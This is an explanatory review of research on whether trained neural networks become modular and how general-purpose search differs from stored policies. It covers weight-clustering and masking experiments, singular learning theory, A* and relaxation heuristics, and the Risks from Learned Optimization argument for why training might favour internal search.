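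In the same discussion, Bushnaq recalled that penalizing connections had led to broader optima in his group's experiments, and said their results supported a link between modularity and breadth. This is direct evidence for the claim Wentworth was trying to prove, but Bushnaq reported it informally and gave no figures.

### What if the parameters change?

Another problem with using curvature to measure breadth is that curvature depends on how we write down the parameters. For the two weights whose product should be 1, with the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but the steepest curvature is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. The rescaling that changes a network's Q-score but not its behaviour can therefore also make an optimum much sharper. Laurent Dinh and colleagues raised this objection in 2017.

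The determinant can't distinguish the two settings, because it is zero at both. The loss is zero all along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, so the formula for the area of an ellipse no longer applies.

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with such cases by measuring how quickly the volume shrinks as the permitted loss gets smaller. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the definition

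λ = lim ε→0 of ε × d(log V(ε))/dε,

where V(ε) is the volume of the region in which the loss is within ε of its minimum. The number λ is the learning coefficient. Roughly, V shrinks as ε to the power λ, so dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 100 if λ is 1, but only by 10 if λ is ½. A lower λ means a broader optimum.

A smooth, reversible change of parameters can stretch or squeeze the region near an optimum only by a limited factor, which doesn't affect the exponent λ. Both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have a λ of ½. If some parameters each add a squared term to the loss and the rest have no effect, λ is half the number of parameters that matter. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore use 2λ as an effective parameter count.

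In the ellipse example, interaction either leaves λ unchanged or lowers it. The area is proportional to e for every b between −2 and 2, so λ stays at 1. When b reaches 2, the loss becomes (x + y)², which depends only on the sum of the parameters, so λ falls to ½.

The theory predicts that an idealised learner, which starts with a probability for every parameter setting and updates it on each data point, assigns more probability to solutions with a low λ. After n data points, most of the probability is in regions where the loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, so a solution's share is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). With 1,000 data points, lowering λ by 1 makes a solution about 1,000 times as probable, but an average loss only 0.007 higher would cancel this advantage. Gradient descent is a different process, so the prediction applies to it only to the extent that it resembles this learner.

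### Do modules leave more freedom?

Bushnaq and colleagues use this theory to give a new argument for modularity. A network is degenerate if its parameters can change without affecting what it computes. For example, if two neurons always have the same activity, the next layer can shift weight from one to the other. Degeneracy can also occur when several neurons always switch on and off together.

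They argue that these freedoms add up if they are in separate modules, but can interfere with each other if the modules interact. Their example of interference is the loss w₁²w₂². When both parameters are zero, either one can change freely, but not both at once, so the settings with zero loss form a cross instead of filling the plane. There seem to be two free directions, but the effective parameter count is 1, so only one parameter's worth of freedom is left. Unconnected modules can't interfere in this way, because changing one never affects how freely the other can change.

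When one module influences another, a change is guaranteed not to interfere only if it preserves every variable passing between them on every data point. Each of these variables is therefore a constraint. This improves on Wentworth's interface argument because it accounts for how the module responds to different inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues also estimate how much the strength of a connection matters. They choose a level ε below which a difference in loss counts as noise. If each variable passes through a single connection of strength w, and the constraints are independent, the freedom lost is proportional to

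1 − 2 log w / log ε.

Suppose ε is 0.0001. A connection of strength 1 then has its full effect, one of strength 0.1 has half that effect, and one of strength 0.01 has none. Two connections of strength 0.1 therefore remove as much freedom as one of strength 1. If this is right, a few strong connections between modules can do less harm than many weak ones.

The argument is only meant to hold if all else is equal. It counts the freedom inside the modules but not the freedom to change the connections between them. Some of that freedom exists only because the modules interact. For example, a network can double the signal one module sends and halve the weight with which the other reads it. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge they can't conclude that more modular networks reliably have lower effective parameter counts. They also accept that non-modular solutions may be more numerous, or that the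 best solution may not be modular. They know of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have an advantage in degeneracy, but that is a weak basis for claiming that modular ones do.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to apply these ideas in a companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*. Their method describes each layer's activity in new coordinates, dropping directions that have no effect on later layers and choosing the rest so that they interact as little as possible. It then builds a graph of the interactions, weights each edge by the logarithm of the interaction's strength, and looks for the division into modules with the highest modularity score.

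Bushnaq and colleagues' method of choosing coordinates produced sparser interactions than principal component analysis, a standard method, in a network that did modular arithmetic and another that classified images. In two small language models, one of them the smallest version of GPT-2, the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Language models may have more features than that, so the modules could be missing from these models, or present but not visible in the coordinates used.

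## Do trained neural networks become modular without being pushed?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers pushed networks towards modularity by adding a cost on connections or by choosing goals that varied in a modular way. Ordinary training does neither, but it still produces some modular structure. The connections in trained networks are often slightly more clustered than expected by chance, and researchers can often remove the weights for one task without greatly reducing performance on another.

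A network can separate its functions without reusing them, though. A network that has to add up two shopping bills could contain two adding circuits, or it could send both bills through the same one. Both designs are modular, but only in the second would improving one circuit make the network better at adding both bills. The evidence that networks separate functions is fairly good, but whether they also reuse them seems to depend on how the task is set up.

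### Clusters of weights

Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to classify pictures of digits or clothing. They compared the n-cut of each network with those of 50 shuffled copies. Without regularization (techniques that discourage overfitting), each of the ten networks was more clustered than all of its shuffled copies. But the difference was small. In the digit networks, about 83.5% of the connection weight, summed over a group's neurons, was on connections to neurons outside the group, compared with 84.7% in the shuffled copies.

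The result also depended on architecture and regularization. The table shows how many networks were more clustered than all 50 of their shuffled copies. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across a whole image. Dropout switches off neurons at random during training, and the penalty on squared weights is a simple form of weight decay.

| | No regularization | Dropout | Penalty on squared weights |
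|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected networks | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Small convolutional networks | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Larger convolutional networks (VGG) | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

It's hard to see why the same penalty has opposite effects in the first two rows. The last row may reflect a problem with the comparison. Without regularization, the VGG networks had an average n-cut of 8.2, but their shuffled copies averaged only 3.8. Shuffling may have left a few channels almost disconnected from the rest, which can make the n-cut misleadingly low.

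Filan and colleagues also examined six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each was more clustered than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but again the differences were mostly small. Architecture had a much larger effect. Inception-V3 had an n-cut of 2.91, compared with an average of 2.94 for its shuffled copies, and VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80, compared with 8.21. Nearly all of the gap between these two networks therefore comes from how their designers arranged the layers.

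When training produces clusters, they seem to come from learning something, not just from many steps of gradient descent. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, too many to memorize. The networks did not become more clustered, even after 1,000 passes through the data. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorized every label and did become more clustered. After the researchers pruned most of the weights, all ten networks were more clustered than all their shuffled copies, by about as much as pruned networks that had learned to recognize real digits.

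This casts some doubt on the idea that clusters correspond to the parts of a task, because random labels have no subproblems to separate. The structure of the task still seems to make some difference. In one experiment, each image contained two pictures side by side, and the network had to add their class numbers and give the last digit of the sum. It could recognise each picture separately and then combine the results. All ten networks trained on this task were more clustered than their shuffled copies, compared with six out of ten when both pictures always had the same class and the network only had to name it. Networks trained to compute 512 polynomials built from the same eight terms were also more clustered than their shuffled copies.

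In another experiment, the researchers expected networks trained on a mixture of two kinds of input to be more clustered than networks trained on either kind alone, because different regions might handle different kinds. They mixed handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. The resulting networks were more clustered than those trained only on digits, but less clustered than those trained only on lines.

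### Adding twice

Even in a strongly clustered network, the clusters might not perform different functions. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, therefore looked for functions directly. They trained a network, froze its weights, and searched for a small set of weights that could still do one part of the task. To find this set, they learned a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for keeping weights that the chosen part didn't need. They could then invert the mask, removing exactly the weights it had kept, to see what the rest of the network could do.

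In one task, a network had to add the numbers in each of two pairs and output only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. A feedforward network, in which signals pass through the layers once, received one pair at a time, so it could have used the same hidden-layer weights for both.

These networks learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. The weights that the mask kept for the first pair gave 100% accuracy on that pair and 1% on the other, which is no better than guessing. When the researchers removed those weights, accuracy fell to 20% on the first pair but was still 94% on the second. When they did the same in a recurrent network, accuracy was 2% on the first pair and 100% on the second.

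The mask can't easily explain this result. Nobody selected the remaining weights for their ability to add the second pair, so they must have learned to do it in the original training. The architecture explains part of the separation, because the two pairs had different inputs and outputs and couldn't share weights in the first or last layer. They could still have shared weights in the layers between.

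Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the hidden ones. The researchers concluded that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike.

Their explanation is that routing is difficult. To reuse an adding circuit, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each sum to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry a signal also transform it, so the network would have to learn a special arrangement of weights to move the numbers without changing their format.

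Spare capacity also makes reuse unnecessary. In another experiment, networks learned a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Only the first layer had to change, since it could unscramble the pixels and pass them to the existing later layers. The networks still mostly used new weights in the later layers until few unused ones were left. Csordás and colleagues made the networks share much more by starting each new mask with a strong bias toward weights already in use. Ordinary training has no such bias and no penalty for duplicating a circuit.

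A network's failure to reuse parts can also affect how it handles new combinations. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then kept only the weights needed for a limited set of commands that still illustrated all the rules. The remaining network did badly on other commands, although the full network had already learned them. Some of the full network's weights were apparently specific to certain combinations of words.

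### Subroutines within one answer

The two additions are independent problems that share a network. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether a network also separates the steps that lead to a single answer. In one task, the network saw four images and had to find the odd one out. Three of the images showed one shape inside another and touching it. The network could learn to check for "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn a template for the combination.

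The researchers used a mask to find a small subnetwork that could check for "inside", then removed it. If the network checks the two conditions separately, removing the subnetwork should hurt performance more when the odd image breaks the "inside" condition than when it breaks the "touching" condition. The original training used neither weight decay nor dropout, so nothing explicitly pushed the network to separate the two checks.

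The results were generally in the expected direction, but choosing which weights to keep is itself a way of fitting a network to a task, so it might produce an apparent subnetwork even in a network that has learned nothing. To check for this, Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. The results for BERT-Small, a small language model, differed significantly from this control, but only three of the six results for ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, did.

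Some networks seemed to separate only one of the two conditions. When the rule combined the number of shapes with whether they touched, ResNet50 appeared to check for touching in a small subnetwork but process number in a more spread-out way. Pretraining on other text made the language model separate its subroutines more reliably, but pretraining had no clear benefit for image recognition.

These experiments are good evidence that ordinary training can produce functional separation, though it doesn't always do so. They can't show how many modules a network has or where the natural boundaries between them are, because the researchers have to decide in advance which subroutines to look for.

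### One network, many tasks

Networks reuse parts more readily when they learn many related tasks together. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 such tasks. Disabling one cluster of neurons impaired the tasks that shared a particular computation and left others unaffected. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo tried to explain why in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024).

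Their networks learned 15 tasks, mostly about directions on a circle. In one, the network saw a direction, remembered it during a delay and then responded in the same direction. In another, it had to respond in the opposite direction. A separate input told the network which task it was doing.

The network stored a direction using a ring attractor, a ring of activity patterns that can each persist without further input. The network's position on the ring records the direction. It used the same ring for the same-direction and opposite-direction tasks but moved to different points on it. To check that it was the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the task input from one task's value to the other's. The ring shifted smoothly, without breaking up or disappearing.

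A dynamical motif is a reusable pattern of activity in a network. Networks trained on two tasks still used the same motifs for both when they were nearly ten times larger and had no noise, so a shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the reason for reuse.

In networks trained on all 15 tasks, different clusters of neurons handled different motifs. When the researchers switched off a cluster involved in delayed responses, performance dropped only on tasks with a delayed response. Across 48 combinations of network design and settings, tasks that shared a computation used similar groups of neurons. Untrained networks showed much less of this pattern, so it came mainly from learning rather than from the structure of the inputs.

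However, how the motifs lined up with individual neurons depended on the network's design. Clear clusters of neurons appeared when activity could not be negative. When activity could be positive or negative, the same tasks still had related activity, but each pattern was spread over many neurons that were also part of other patterns. Most of the networks also had penalties on activity and weights. This fits Dorrell and colleagues' finding that neurons specialise when activity is penalised and can't be negative. So although Driscoll and colleagues added nothing specifically to encourage modules, some ordinary design choices probably encouraged specialised neurons. The shared motifs are better evidence of what the tasks themselves produce, since they appeared in every design they tried.

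#### Learning a new task from old parts

The motifs also helped networks learn new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except one, in which the network remembers a direction and then responds in the opposite direction. When they then trained only the weights from a single new task input, the networks learned the missing task quickly.

Networks first trained on only two tasks learned the new task about as quickly if one of the two involved memory and the other involved responding in the opposite direction. If neither involved an opposite response, learning was slower and less reliable, although the networks still reused their memory motif. Some tasks needed a computation that no other task used, and networks generally learned these less well by this method than by ordinary training.

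The argument from changing goals predicts this benefit. But the networks developed their motifs while learning many tasks at once, before they were tested on adaptation, so fast adaptation didn't produce the motifs. In this respect the experiment is more like the one by Espinosa-Soto and Wagner, whose gene networks had to maintain two patterns of activity.

The results support the claim that varied tasks with shared subproblems lead to shared parts. They are weaker evidence that variety alone does so, because researchers built the tasks from a few common elements, such as memory and categorisation. Computations that only one task needed tended to form their own clusters. Even a network trained on a single task used the same ring attractor for remembering a direction and for responding, so some reuse doesn't require several tasks.

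*A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes a similar pattern in 20 networks that each learned five decision tasks. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping patterns of activity, while the fifth, which relied on working memory, used an almost entirely separate set. Brains may also reuse patterns of activity. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same patterns carried relevant information in more than one task.

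Shared outputs may explain better than recurrence why these networks reused their parts when the adding networks did not. All 15 of Driscoll and colleagues' tasks used the same output neurons, but the two additions had separate ones. Recurrence can't be the whole explanation, because Csordás and colleagues' recurrent networks also learned addition twice. Shared inputs seem less important than shared outputs, since two of the 15 tasks drew on different stimulus inputs and still used the same ring attractor. Giving each task its own outputs would be a good test of whether sharing them leads to reuse.

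### Components of a language model

Language models learn from far more varied material than any of these networks. Some contain separate subnetworks called experts, with a router that sends each piece of text to only a few. Engineers build in this division, so even highly specialised experts would show only that training can use modules. Models without built-in experts are a better test of whether training creates them.

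In such models, a single neuron or attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) often has no clear function of its own. Some researchers therefore look for modules in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that if gradient descent encodes mechanisms in the weights, it makes sense to look for them there. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats a network's weights as a sum of components, one for each mechanism. These components don't have to correspond to separate groups of neurons.

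In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a version of this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They divided its weight matrices into simple pieces and trained a second network to predict which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. The model needed an average of 205 of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use, or about 2%, at any one position.

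Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. For example, two together detected the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, so the architecture's divisions don't explain these roles. The researchers could also edit the weights by hand to change how the model predicted emotions, and the effects were predictable.

The 2% figure is less impressive than it looks, because the method penalizes the use of each piece. The method also relies on the assumption that the model uses different mechanisms on different inputs. The more informative test is whether the model still works without the supposedly unnecessary pieces.

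The model still works, but not as well, with only the pieces that the second network predicted were necessary at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the other pieces, the model's prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. When they weakened those pieces by random amounts instead, the error was 2.84, equivalent to about 27% of training.

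The researchers also searched for the most damaging combination of removals that left the necessary pieces in place. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is zero when two models make identical predictions. It was 0.8 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions had little in common with the originals. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that even a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack. Still, the supposedly unnecessary pieces can affect the output, so either the method divides the model in the wrong places or the model's mechanisms are not fully separable.

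This decomposition tests whether a model uses different parts on different inputs, but not whether those parts communicate through narrow interfaces. Two parts could be active at different times and still depend on many of the same signals. The parts are also very small. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group them into larger components but rarely used it, because most parts made sense individually. Their results are therefore evidence of small, specialised parts, but provide little evidence about whether a language model has a module as large as a world model or a search process.

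## What is general-purpose search?

Wentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. His example is a man whose job included building a prototype office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The man did most of these things only once, so he can't have learned a separate routine for each.

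Search in this sense is only the planning part of problem-solving. Gathering information, updating a model of the world and carrying out the plan are separate abilities. A general-purpose search only has to handle a broad range of problems, ideally in a realistic environment. Solving every possible problem would be computationally infeasible.

### Why not generate plans and discard the bad ones?

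Wentworth wrote his definition after finding that many people pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete plans, throwing out the unpromising ones and repeating. He argues that people mostly don't plan this way. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might notice that her calendar is nearly full, find a free slot, and then pick whichever store is closest to where she'll be, without ever comparing complete trips.

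Suppose she has 50 possible time slots, 12 stores and 4 routes to each store. That makes 2,400 complete plans. If she chooses the slot first, then the store, then the route, she considers at most 66 options.

This saving depends on making the choices in the right order. Wentworth's earlier essay *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* distinguishes taut constraints, which are hard to satisfy later, from slack ones, which are easy. If a holiday budget is $1,000 and flights cost $800, someone who picks the hotel first will probably have to pick again.

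Leon Lang, commenting on the 2022 essay, asked whether babbling, or generating candidates, comes back at the next level down, since an app that shows which stores are open still has to go through a database of stores. Wentworth replied that generating candidates is fine once a problem has few dimensions, but it scales very badly as the number grows, so most of the work is reducing a big problem to small ones.

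### A* in a small maze

A*, a path-finding algorithm from 1968, shows how a search can avoid comparing whole plans. Suppose the exit of a maze is 8 metres due east of the start, and three corridors leave the start:

- One runs 4 metres east to junction A, where a winding corridor of 12 metres leads to the exit.
- One runs 3 metres north and then 4 metres east to junction B, where a corridor of 7 metres leads to the exit.
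- One runs 5 metres west to junction C, where more corridors begin.

For each place n that it has reached but not yet explored from, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the length of the shortest route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. Here the estimate is the straight-line distance to the exit.

| Junction | Distance so far, g | Straight line to exit, h | Total, f |
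|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 13 | 18 |

A* always continues from the place with the lowest total. It starts with A and finds that the winding corridor reaches the exit after 16 metres in all. It keeps searching because B's total is only 12, so a route through B could be shorter. The route through B reaches the exit after 14 metres in all. The exit now has the lowest total, so the search ends.

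The search never explores the corridors beyond C. A corridor can't be shorter than a straight line, so any route through C must be at least 18 metres long. More generally, Pearl (1983) explains in *On the Discovery and Generation of Certain Heuristics* that A* returns a shortest route whenever h never exceeds the true remaining distance. With no estimate (h = 0 everywhere), A* would explore from C before B, because C is closer to the start.

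Along the way, A* solves subproblems, such as the shortest route to B. It does evaluate alternatives, but they are partial routes.

### Where heuristics come from

The straight-line distance is a heuristic, a rule that narrows the options a search considers. Such rules are specialised. Straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, to use one of Wentworth's examples. A search that needed somebody to supply a new heuristic for every kind of problem wouldn't be very general.

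Wentworth answers that there are general methods for producing heuristics, and the best understood is problem relaxation. You ignore some of the constraints, solve the easier problem, and use its solution as a guide to the original. If you ignore a maze's walls, for example, the shortest route is a straight line, and its length is the estimate that A* used.

Pearl shows how a program could do this mechanically. His main example is a puzzle with eight numbered tiles on a 3 × 3 board, where a player slides tiles into the empty cell until they are in order. A tile can move to another cell if that cell is empty and next to the tile. Each way of deleting these conditions gives a different heuristic:

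- Without either condition, a tile can reach its place in one move, so the estimate is the number of misplaced tiles.
- If cells must be adjacent but needn't be empty, tiles can pass over each other. The estimate is the sum of their distances from their places, counted along rows and columns.
- If the cell must be empty but needn't be adjacent, any tile can jump into the gap. The estimate is the number of jumps needed.

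A tile in the corner opposite its correct position adds 1 to the first estimate and 4 to the second. None of these estimates can be too high, because any solution to the real puzzle also solves the relaxed one. The jumping version gives only a slightly better estimate than counting misplaced tiles, and it first appeared in 1979, eleven years after A*. Pearl takes this as a sign that systematic deletion can reveal heuristics that people overlook.

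Relaxing a problem doesn't always make it easier, though. If tiles could also jump diagonally over each other, solutions might be shorter, but the search would have more moves to consider at every step. Pearl also cites Marco Valtorta's result that solving the relaxed problems by blind search makes the whole process take more work than a blind search of the original problem.

Relaxation therefore helps only if the relaxed problem can be solved quickly. When tiles can pass over each other, a program can plan for each tile separately, so on an N × N board the work grows only as N⁴, while solving the real puzzle normally takes exponential time. Pearl suggests looking for this kind of independence between subgoals, but he doesn't claim that a program could recognise every easy problem. Lang similarly said that "relax the problem" isn't a clear instruction to people unless they already have some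 sense of which parts to drop. Relaxation shows that general-purpose generators of heuristics exist, but not that they work well on every problem.

### Subgoals and stored solutions

The maze program is retargetable, meaning that it can pursue a different goal when only the goal input changes. If the destination were C instead of the exit, the program would calculate straight-line distances to C and otherwise run as before.

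This also lets a search call itself. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can use the same procedure to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. A procedure that could only search for routes to Seattle couldn't find the first of these.

Suppose every route through a maze passes 20 forks with two branches each, so there are about a million routes. If a wall with a single gap crosses the maze halfway, every route must go through that gap. A program can then search separately for the best route to the gap and the best route from it, with only 1,024 possibilities in each half.

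In *Mazes and Duality*, a talk from 2020, Wentworth points out that the same gap is useful for many pairs of start and end points, but that finding it will probably be as hard as solving the maze. Looking for the gap therefore makes most sense for a system that faces many problems in the same environment.

Such a system can also cache solutions, storing them for reuse. Someone who starts many trips by going to the station only has to plan that part once. Wentworth doesn't count a cached solution as a heuristic, because it mostly speeds up the search rather than steering it. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed, arguing that heuristics and caching both replace a hard problem with a related easy one, which is easy either because it has fewer constraints or because its answer is already known. A system that caches enough solutions may rarely have to search.

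### Heuristics for an environment

Wentworth also responds to the problem of specialised heuristics by arguing that heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Finding a slot in the calendar is a good first step in planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday for someone with very little free time, but it's much less useful for any of these goals if the person has plenty of time.

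He gives two reasons. First, problems in the same environment share constraints, such as physical laws, human laws and a limited budget, and often the same few constraints are the hardest to satisfy. Relaxing the others will then produce similar heuristics for many goals. Second, if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, controlling the few summaries that link distant parts of the world should help with many goals.

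Straight-line distance works as a heuristic for most road trips, but it can mislead. Suppose the goal is directly across a river 1 kilometre wide, and the only bridge is 10 kilometres upstream. The estimate at the start is 1 kilometre, but the real distance is 21. A* explores every reachable place whose distance from the start plus estimated distance to the goal is less than the length of the best route, so it would also search about 10 kilometres downstream. It would still find the shortest route, because the estimate is never too high, but the heuristic would save little work.

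Straight-line distance might still work well for goals on the near side of the river, so its usefulness depends partly on the goal. But a better heuristic for crossing is the distance to the bridge plus the distance from the bridge to the goal, which works for every destination on the far side. The traveller has to learn where the bridge is, which is a fact about the environment.

Wentworth's claim is most convincing for goals of the same general type, such as reaching a place. He supports it with examples and these two arguments, but does not measure how well heuristics transfer between goals.

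### What does the definition let in?

Oliver Sourbut thought the definition slightly too broad, because it seems to include solving least-squares problems by matrix inversion. Least squares finds the formula that best fits some data, by making the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. To fit a line y = bx to the points (1, 2) and (2, 3), for example, the answer is

b = (1 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (1² + 2²) = 1.6.

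With more unknowns, the division becomes a matrix inversion. The method returns the best value of b for any suitable data, but it does so without evaluating any other value.

Sourbut would reserve "search" for processes that make proposals and weigh them. On his account, a person who solves a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix searches before the inversion, when she recognizes the kind of problem, thinks of the method and judges that it will work. If the problem had too many dimensions, she might reject inversion as impractical and think of another method. A skilled person may need only one proposal.

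In *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov defines search more narrowly than Wentworth does. For Vendrov, a search evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best, and the more it evaluates, the more search-like it is. A* and gradient descent are clear examples, and a thermostat is a clear counterexample. He considers human problem-solving "not very search-like", because people may directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities. Wentworth counts it as search because people can take on many different goals.

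Alex Turner objected to the name. He asked why Wentworth didn't call the process "general-purpose planning", since "search" brings to mind specific algorithms, though he admitted that "planning" has misleading associations too. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of algorithms like A*, because those don't look like babble and prune either.

A commenter on Vendrov's essay objected that Wentworth's definition would include even lookup tables. One reply was that it excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. This only partly answers the objection. In a maze with 1,000 junctions, a table with 999,000 rows could give the next move for every combination of current position and destination. It could be retargeted to any junction in the maze without doing any search.

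Wentworth's definition, like Garrabrant's type for agents, describes inputs and outputs but leaves open how the process works. This is reasonable for defining an ability, but a claim about architecture needs evidence from inside the system, or from tests that a stored policy would fail. *Searching for Search* (2022) warns that the range of possible search algorithms is much larger than the usual examples suggest, so a network's version might not look like A*.

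### Telling search from a stored policy

A stored policy is a fixed set of responses, such as a table or a collection of rules, that an agent follows without computing a plan. Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish it from search.

One sign of search is that the system makes intermediate plans. Before the maze program takes a step, it holds partial routes to A, B and C, whereas the table of next moves holds no routes. But a system that has memorised a route can also contain information about later steps, so finding future moves inside a system isn't enough to show that it searches. The plan should also form while the system works on the problem, and changing the plan should change what the system does.

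Evidence that a system evaluates alternatives would be stronger. If an experimenter changed B's total from 12 to 17, the maze program would take the 16-metre route through A. A switch like this is hard to explain if the system never compares its options. Finding no such comparisons is less informative, because a very efficient search might consider only one option. Vendrov himself says that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action.

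Search should also benefit from extra computation. If the maze program has time to explore only from the start and A, its best route is 16 metres long. If it also has time to explore from B, it finds a 14-metre route. Extra time wouldn't improve a route stored in a table. Testing whether extra computation helps can give false positives, since some calculations that aren't searches also become more accurate with more steps. It can also miss a search that has already found the best plan.

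AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, shows why it matters when the computation happens. With look-ahead switched on, it considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move, but its neural network can also choose a move without looking ahead. Vendrov is unsure but expects that the network alone isn't searching, because its training taught it to imitate the results of search. Its good moves could therefore reflect searches done during training.

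The remaining evidence is success on new goals when only the goal input changes. A table of routes to one exit fails this test, but the table with 999,000 rows passes it for every destination in its maze. The test therefore needs goals that the system couldn't have stored answers for, and it helps to change the maze as well. The goals must also be ones that simple rules handle badly. In an open field, "walk straight towards the goal" works for every destination without any search, but in the small maze it leads to A and the longer route.

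Nathan Helm-Burger suggested also testing whether a system can produce new heuristics or only reuse a few it already has. The maze program, which searches within only one kind of problem, would fail this test because a programmer gave it the straight-line rule.

The results may also differ between goals in the same system. A driver who has memorized her route to work might search for a route only when a road is closed, so tests on her normal commute would find a stored policy.

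## Why might selection favour search over stored responses?

A stored policy gives its answer at once, whereas a search takes time and memory whenever it runs, so search needs some advantage to make up for this. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential account of what that advantage might be. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer produced by training. It can have a single fixed objective, so it isn't necessarily a general-purpose search.

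Hubinger and colleagues don't expect every task to produce a system that searches. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training on that game need not produce search.

### Leaving the choice until later

Whatever a selection process fixes in advance has to suit every situation the system will meet, whereas a choice the system makes while running only has to suit its current situation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore argue that varied environments favour systems that do some of the optimizing themselves.

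They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Picking the best of about a million options takes 20 bits. In their model, training can supply P bits in total, and the environment contains N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training spends f(x) bits on finding a system that can supply x bits of its own in any situation, and spreads the rest evenly over the N situations. Each situation then gets

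(P − f(x))/N + x

bits.

Suppose P is 10,000 bits, and finding a system whose own search supplies x = 20 bits takes f(x) = 1,000 bits. With 10 situations, each gets 1,000 bits without search and 920 with it. With 50 situations, search makes no difference. With 1,000 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 29 with it. Search is better when the number of situations, N, is greater than f(x)/x, which is 50 here. P doesn't appear in this condition, so once P is large enough to find such a system, adding situations makes search more worthwhile but adding training doesn't.

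Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and say that many of its assumptions are questionable. The most important assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. "Stay against the left wall" works in every maze without loops, so a thousand such mazes count as one situation, and search has no advantage. The model also assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that optimization looks much the same in any environment. That is doubtful if an efficient search needs heuristics that fit its environment.

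Wentworth states another premise explicitly, that the best choice must vary in a way the system can predict from information available at run time. A driver who can't find out which road is blocked gains nothing by waiting to choose her route. He also says that nobody has fully formalised the argument, and that the Gooder Regulator theorem captures only part of it.

Even if both premises hold, the argument only favours responding to local information, which a thermostat does without search. Search has an advantage only if the right response is hard to express as a rule, as seems to be the case in chess. In 2019 the best programs for chess, Go and shogi used learned heuristics to guide a tree search that programmers had written by hand. Hubinger and colleagues expected most other trained models of the time to be collections of heuristics, since developers used far more computation to train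 them than to run them.

### A table, a map and a rule

The argument from compactness is that one search procedure can replace many stored responses. An early version of it was a response to "universal plans", which Marcel Schoppers proposed in the 1980s. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* describes these as functions that assign an action to every possible state. Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the table for such a plan must, in general, grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. If the right action depends on 20 yes-or-no facts, the table has to cover about a million situations, and with 30 facts, about a billion. Ginsberg concluded that a system has to do some of its reasoning at run time.

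Hubinger and colleagues also claim that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a search procedure is a compressed version of all the responses it would give. They suggest that search could arise even from training on a single maze, if the maze is long enough and the pressure for short descriptions is strong enough. For example, a route through two-way forks takes one bit per fork to store. A search program of 500 characters, or 4,000 bits, is shorter than the route only if the route has more than 4,000 forks. The system must also be able to see the maze at run time, or it would need to store the maze too.

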